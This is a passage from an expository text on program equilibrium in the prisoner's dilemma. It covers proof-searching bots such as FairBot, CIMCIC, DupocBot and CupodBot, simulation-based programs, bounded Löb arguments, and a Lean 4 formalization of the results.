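They hoped that a proof like this would be easier to apply to human institutions. Two companies might inspect each other's policies and sign a document stating that the document itself shows they will both cooperate. If each company's policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will, the document is correct.

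Payor's lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does, so it doesn't settle the question. Lines 1 to 4 of its proof derive Löb's premise, □x → x, from Payor's premise, □(□x → x) → x. To derive Payor's premise from Löb's, we would normally use Löb's theorem.

The three derivability conditions are not enough on their own either. If we read □P as simply P, all three hold, and so does □P → P for every P, but PA still doesn't prove every P. A proof of Löb's theorem therefore has to use some further fact about provability. (On this reading, the premise of Payor's lemma reduces to x, so the lemma remains true.)

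A proof that refers to itself might supply the further fact, but line 1 needs a justification. It isn't an axiom, and a proof checker could confirm it only after accepting the whole proof, including line 1. The sentence ψ avoids this problem because we can write it down before proving anything about it.

### CIMCIC

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates unconditionally. Critch and colleagues also studied a program called CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". With budget k, it cooperates if and only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that

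if CIMCIC cooperates with this opponent, then the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC.

CIMCIC is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates only when it has proved that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and soundness makes that implication true. So whenever CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent does too.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other for all large k, even though each is willing to cooperate only if the other will. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 symbols that they both cooperate. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the implication each program searches for. When k is large, this longer proof still fits into k symbols, so both programs cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem, with f(k) equal to k/2, then shows that they cooperate without assuming that the first proof exists. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate with each other.

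With no limit on the proof search, CIMCIC does exactly what FairBot does. Let a be CIMCIC's cooperation and b its opponent's, so that a ↔ □(a → b). On the chain of worlds, a is true as long as b is true at every lower world. At the first world where b fails, a is true, so a → b fails there and a is false at every higher world. Payor's rule, a ↔ □(□a → b), gives the same values.

The rules therefore differ only when proof length matters. For example, an opponent might run the program it is playing against and copy the result. CIMCIC can prove directly from this code that the opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does, so it cooperates after a short proof. FairBot has to prove that the opponent cooperates, which depends on what FairBot does, so it needs the longer argument by the bounded Löb theorem.

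### Running the opponent's program instead

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed that programs simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. Each program cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability ε, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another one inside it, but at every level the program has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating. The chain of simulations therefore ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, there are 19 nested simulations on average, and the chance of more than 100 is about 0.6%.

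These programs are not quite unexploitable. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability ε and loses a point when it does. But no player gains by submitting a different program, provided that it always finishes. Suppose that this program cooperates with probability q against the simulating one. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the other player gets

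1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

on average. If ε is less than one half, this is highest when q is 1, and the player gets 2 points. A pair of simulating programs is therefore a Nash equilibrium with mutual cooperation.

The method is harder to extend to three players. If each program simulates both of the others, each run starts 2(1 − ε) more on average, and if ε is less than one half, there is a positive chance that the simulations never end. If all runs at the same depth use the same random draw, they all stop together, and the process ends with probability 1. Levine notes that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) have characterised the equilibria that simulation-based programs can reach.

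The table compares a FairBot whose budget is large enough for the proofs it needs with a simulating program.

| | FairBot with budget k | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|
| Against its own copy | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| Against CooperateBot | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| Against DefectBot | both defect | cooperates with probability ε, otherwise defects |
| Against a program that always cooperates, but with no short proof of this | defects | cooperates |
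| Against a program that never finishes | defects | may never finish |
| Cost against its own copy | a search through strings of up to k symbols | about 1/ε runs of the program |

FairBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can analyse. A program that simulates its opponent doesn't need the opponent's cooperation to be easy to verify, but its prediction is reliable only if the opponent behaves the same way in the real match as in the simulation. An opponent that could tell the difference, perhaps by checking a clock, could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match.

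The other main difference is speed. Oesterheld argued that simulation is more efficient because the time needed to search through all strings grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second, but this works only if the programmers know roughly what the opponent's code will look like. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and tolerance for different implementations. They conjecture that a practical FairBot could run on an ordinary computer, but leave the question open.

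A program can also act on proofs about an opponent's random behaviour. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two of these programs play each other with large enough proof-search budgets, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent.

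A proof-searching program and a simulating one can cooperate with each other. Suppose FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with certainty. The simulating program cooperates with certainty if FairBot cooperates with it, so a short proof that FairBot cooperates can be extended into a proof that the simulating program does so with certainty. By the bounded Löb theorem, FairBot cooperates when its proof-search budget is large enough. The simulating program then cooperates too, although it usually has to run FairBot's entire proof search to determine FairBot's move.

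## Failed searches and machine-checked outcomes, 2022 to 2026

Two FairBots cooperate because their searches succeed. Other matches depend on a search that fails, and proving that a search failed can take a much longer proof than proving that it succeeded. If a search finds a proof, PA can verify it with a proof whose length grows only polynomially with the length of the one found. If a search through proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing, PA can prove this too, but the obvious proof checks every string up to that length and is far longer than k. A program with a proof budget of k symbols may therefore be unable to prove that another program's search failed.

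### A program that does the opposite of what it proves

Duclaux and colleagues use the program AntiBot to show that some search failures can never be proved within the budget. AntiBot plays against a copy of itself and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects in this match. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

1. Suppose that AntiBot finds a proof that it defects. Then it cooperates, so the proof system has proved a falsehood.
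2. If the system is sound, there is therefore no such proof within k symbols, and AntiBot defects.
3. So "AntiBot defects" is true, but every proof of it is longer than k symbols.

AntiBot defects only because its search fails. If the consequences of every failed search had a proof within that search's length limit, "AntiBot defects" would have a proof of at most k symbols, which line 3 rules out.

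If *a* stands for "AntiBot defects", AntiBot's source code gives *a* ↔ ¬□ₖ*a*. This is Gödel's equation with a limit *k* on proof length, the same form as Parikh's sentence about its own proof length. Like Parikh's sentence, *a* is provable, but every proof of it is longer than the limit.

### CupodBot and an open question

Critch and colleagues call a FairBot with budget k DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also define its mirror image, CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CupodBot defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. With a budget of ten symbols, it cooperates even with DefectBot, but a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough for it to prove that DefectBot defects, and so to defect itself.

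When k is large, two DupocBots cooperate and, by the same argument, two CupodBots defect. Many readers expected CupodBot to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot. CupodBot seems friendlier because, if the proof system is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot(k) plays CupodBot(k). With no limit on the search, CupodBot is the program R, which cooperates with FairBot while FairBot defects against it. The argument for that result doesn't apply when the search is limited, because PA can then prove that the search has failed.

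DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, which leaves three possible outcomes. Both programs cooperate if DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot's search fails. Both defect if CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot's search fails. If neither finds a proof, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this third outcome.

They considered a symmetry argument. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, which suggests that the programs must take opposite actions. They thought this wasn't quite valid, because the swap doesn't extend to the proof checker that both programs use. For example, if the checker codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a proof about cooperation and the corresponding proof about defection may have different lengths.

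### Exchanging the two actions in every proof

Duclaux and colleagues answered the question for a proof system, S, in which the exchange does extend to the proofs. S is PA with two new constants, which we will write as coop and def, and the axiom

(coop = 0 ∧ def = 1) ∨ (coop = 1 ∧ def = 0).

The axiom states that the constants stand for 0 and 1 without settling which is which. S also has as an axiom the same sentence with coop and def exchanged. The argument is as follows:

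1. Take any proof in S and exchange coop and def in every formula. The axioms of PA contain neither constant, so they don't change. The axiom about the actions turns into its exchanged version, which is also an axiom. The rules of logic don't depend on which constants appear. The result is therefore a proof with exactly the same number of symbols.
2. So a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its exchanged version does.
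3. Now exchange the actions throughout a program's source code, including in the sentence it searches for. By line 2, the old search and the new one succeed or fail together. If we do this to both programs in a match, both therefore switch to the opposite action.
4. Exchanging the actions turns DupocBot(k) into CupodBot(k) and CupodBot(k) into DupocBot(k), so the new match is the old one with the players' seats swapped. By line 3, the program in each seat takes the opposite action from the program that sat there before. So CupodBot's action is the opposite of DupocBot's.
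5. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Therefore DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Line 3 requires that exchanging the constants coop and def turn a name for DupocBot into a name for CupodBot. A sentence of S refers to a program by its code number, but an ordinary numeral contains neither constant, so the exchange would leave it unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name a program by a recipe that starts from the smaller of two codes, the program's own and that of its exchanged version, and specifies where to put coop and def. Exchanging the constants in the recipe then produces a name for the exchanged program.

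The result holds for every k because the argument doesn't require estimating the length of a proof. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 points and CupodBot gets 0. Both searches fail, so "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" is another true sentence with no proof in S of k symbols or fewer. The same argument applies to any unexploitable program that plays against its own exchanged version, such as CIMCIC.

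The proof depends on the exact symmetry of S, whereas Critch and colleagues had asked about an unspecified extension of PA. In a system where exchanging the actions adds even one symbol to a proof, DupocBot might find a proof of exactly k symbols while the corresponding proof for CupodBot has k + 1. Both programs would then cooperate. Symmetry alone can't exclude this, though there is no particular reason to expect it for large k. Without the second version of the axiom, S itself would have this problem, because a proof would need extra steps to derive one version from the other.

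The outcome also depends on the budgets being equal. Suppose CupodBot has budget k and DupocBot has a budget K large enough for a proof that checks every string of k symbols. K has more than k digits, so any proof within CupodBot's budget is too short to mention DupocBot. CupodBot therefore finds no proof and cooperates. DupocBot can prove this by checking all the strings, so it cooperates too.

### DIMCID always defects

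Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They stated, in an example marked as easy, that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID looks for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q, so

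p ↔ □ₖ(p ∨ q).

One more step turns a proof of p into a proof of p ∨ q. So if p has a proof somewhat shorter than k symbols, DIMCID finds a proof of p ∨ q and defects, which makes p true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is provable for large k, so DIMCID defects whatever q is.

The implication "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true even though CooperateBot never defects, because DIMCID defects and an implication with a false premise is true. The agent that takes five dollars instead of ten makes the same mistake as DIMCID when it acts on a spurious proof. CIMCIC also searches for a proof of an implication about its own action, but it avoids this mistake because it cooperates when it finds the proof, which makes the premise true.

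The result also settles another open problem from Critch and colleagues, the match between DupocBot and DIMCID. DIMCID defects when k is large, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so both defect.

### CupodTrollBot

Duclaux and colleagues could not determine the outcome of the match between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's source code is exactly that of CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

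DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) are different programs, so if S is sound, it contains no proof that they are the same, and CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot at every budget. This argument relies on the soundness of S, but DupocBot has to find a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

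A proof that short would also show that S has no short contradiction. Con(n) is the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. A contradiction implies everything, so if S could prove one in slightly fewer than k symbols, it could also prove within k symbols that DupocBot is CupodBot, and CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. Adding a few lines to a proof that the search fails therefore gives a proof of Con(n) for an n only slightly below k. Those lines must include the number k, which adds about (log k)² symbols.

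The converse also roughly holds. S easily refutes the claim that DupocBot is CupodBot, so a proof of that claim would lead to a contradiction in a few more steps. If Con(n) had a proof somewhat shorter than k symbols for some n a little above k, DupocBot would have the proof it needs and cooperate.

CupodTrollBot is contrived, but the same difficulty arises with DBot, which runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To prove this, DupocBot must prove that its own search against DefectBot fails.

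### How long is a proof that there is no short contradiction?

In 1979, as Pudlák (2016) recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Harvey Friedman proved that every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. The result applies to a large class of theories, each proving the statement about itself. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes the sentence behind this bound, which states that it has no proof of at most m symbols. "AntiBot defects" is a sentence of this kind. If AntiBot has budget m and a again stands for "AntiBot defects", we can outline the argument as follows:

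1. The sentence a has no proof within m symbols.
2. Suppose that it did have one. S could verify this proof, which would prove □ₘa and hence ¬a. Verification takes a number of symbols polynomial in m, so S would have a contradiction within M symbols, where M is also polynomial in m.
3. S can carry out line 2, so it has a short proof of Con(M) → a.
4. If Con(M) had a proof much shorter than m symbols, a would have a proof within m symbols, which contradicts line 1.

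The shortest proof of Con(M) therefore has at least about m symbols, and m is roughly a fixed root of M. For S, Duclaux and colleagues bound the work of verification by a polynomial of degree 16, so this argument gives an ε of about 1/16.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the lower bound. If a theory proved its own consistency, it could prove Con(n) for any particular n by substituting n into the general statement. This would add only about log n symbols, so for large n the proof would be shorter than the lower bound of n^ε.

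Friedman also asked whether Con(n) has proofs of polynomial length, and Pudlák showed in 1986 that it does. These proofs use a formula that defines truth for sentences of limited complexity, instead of checking every string separately.

DupocBot needs a proof of about n symbols, and whether one exists is still open. Pudlák reports a stronger lower bound, of order n/(log n)², for proof systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object it has shown to exist. This is still less than n, so it doesn't rule out a proof that fits the budget. The answer may depend on details of how the system writes its proofs, since a proof of, say, 10n symbols would be too long.

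The gap between budgets and proof lengths would be larger if the opponent searched in a stronger theory. To show that a search in PA+1 finds nothing, DupocBot would need to prove in PA that PA+1 has no short contradiction. Pudlák conjectured that such proofs don't have polynomial length. This will be hard to prove, because it would imply that P ≠ NP. PA can have polynomial-length proofs of this kind even for some theories it can't prove consistent. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* adds to PA a weaker consistency statement that PA can't prove, and shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs that the resulting theory has no short contradiction.

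### Matches that depend on the answer

Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy. They determined the outcomes of 69 pairings for large budgets. For the other nine, they proved which outcome follows if the relevant search succeeds and which follows if it fails. Their tables assume that no proof of a failed search fits within the budget, which they label a convention.

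One of the nine is CupodBot against CIMCIC. Critch and colleagues had also left this match open, after narrowing it to three outcomes. If CIMCIC proves that its own cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Duclaux and colleagues add that either proof would yield a proof of Con(n) about as short as the one DupocBot needs against CupodTrollBot.

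Critch and colleagues also asked whether PrudentBot has a version with a proof budget. Duclaux and colleagues define one that runs both of PrudentBot's tests, including the one about DefectBot, in S with budget k. Its behavior depends on the same open question, whether the proofs about failed searches fit in the budget. If they do, it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy. If they don't, it defects against both.

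With unlimited search, PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1 for the DefectBot test. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. That is true if every search must use S, but a program could run the DefectBot test in S with the extra axiom that S is consistent. This axiom gives a proof of a few lines that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails, and the proof is only slightly longer than the number k. Such a PrudentBot should cooperate with DupocBot when k is large, by the bounded Löb theorem.

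### What the Lean kernel checks

Duclaux and colleagues formalized these results in Lean 4, a language for definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. They believe this is the first such formalization of program games with limited proof search. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 lines prove that S can verify its own proofs with polynomial overhead, a step that takes one line in the table for the bounded Löb theorem.

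The authors designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable language models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every proof step and rejects invalid ones, whoever wrote them. Lean also lets users leave gaps in a proof and mark them as unfinished, but this formalization has none.

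The kernel checks that the theorems follow from the definitions and axioms, but it can't check that the definitions capture their intended meaning. For example, if the definition of proof length left out some of the symbols, the theorems about it would still be valid, but they would be about a different quantity. A reader therefore has to trust Lean, its three standard axioms, and the library by Saitou and Noguchi that supplies PA and the coding of proofs. The reader also has to check ten further definitions, such as those of proof length, the names of programs and what it means for a program to take an action, but this is far less work than reading 159,000 lines.

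The kernel checks theorems about what the programs would do rather than running them, since their searches would take far too long. Some theorems cover every budget, such as the one about DupocBot and CupodBot, while others cover every sufficiently large budget, such as the one that DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot. The proof of the latter doesn't determine how large the budget must be, because it uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that the proof DupocBot needs exists but doesn't give its length.

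Duclaux and colleagues name a Lean library by A. M. Berns, also from 2026, as the closest earlier work. Berns formalized the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, whose searches have no length limit, so the library needs no definition of proof length and doesn't describe how a program runs. We can always calculate the outcome of a match between modal agents, even when their searches fail. But these agents need an oracle to act, whereas the programs of Duclaux and colleagues always finish, even in the nine matches whose outcome nobody can yet determine.
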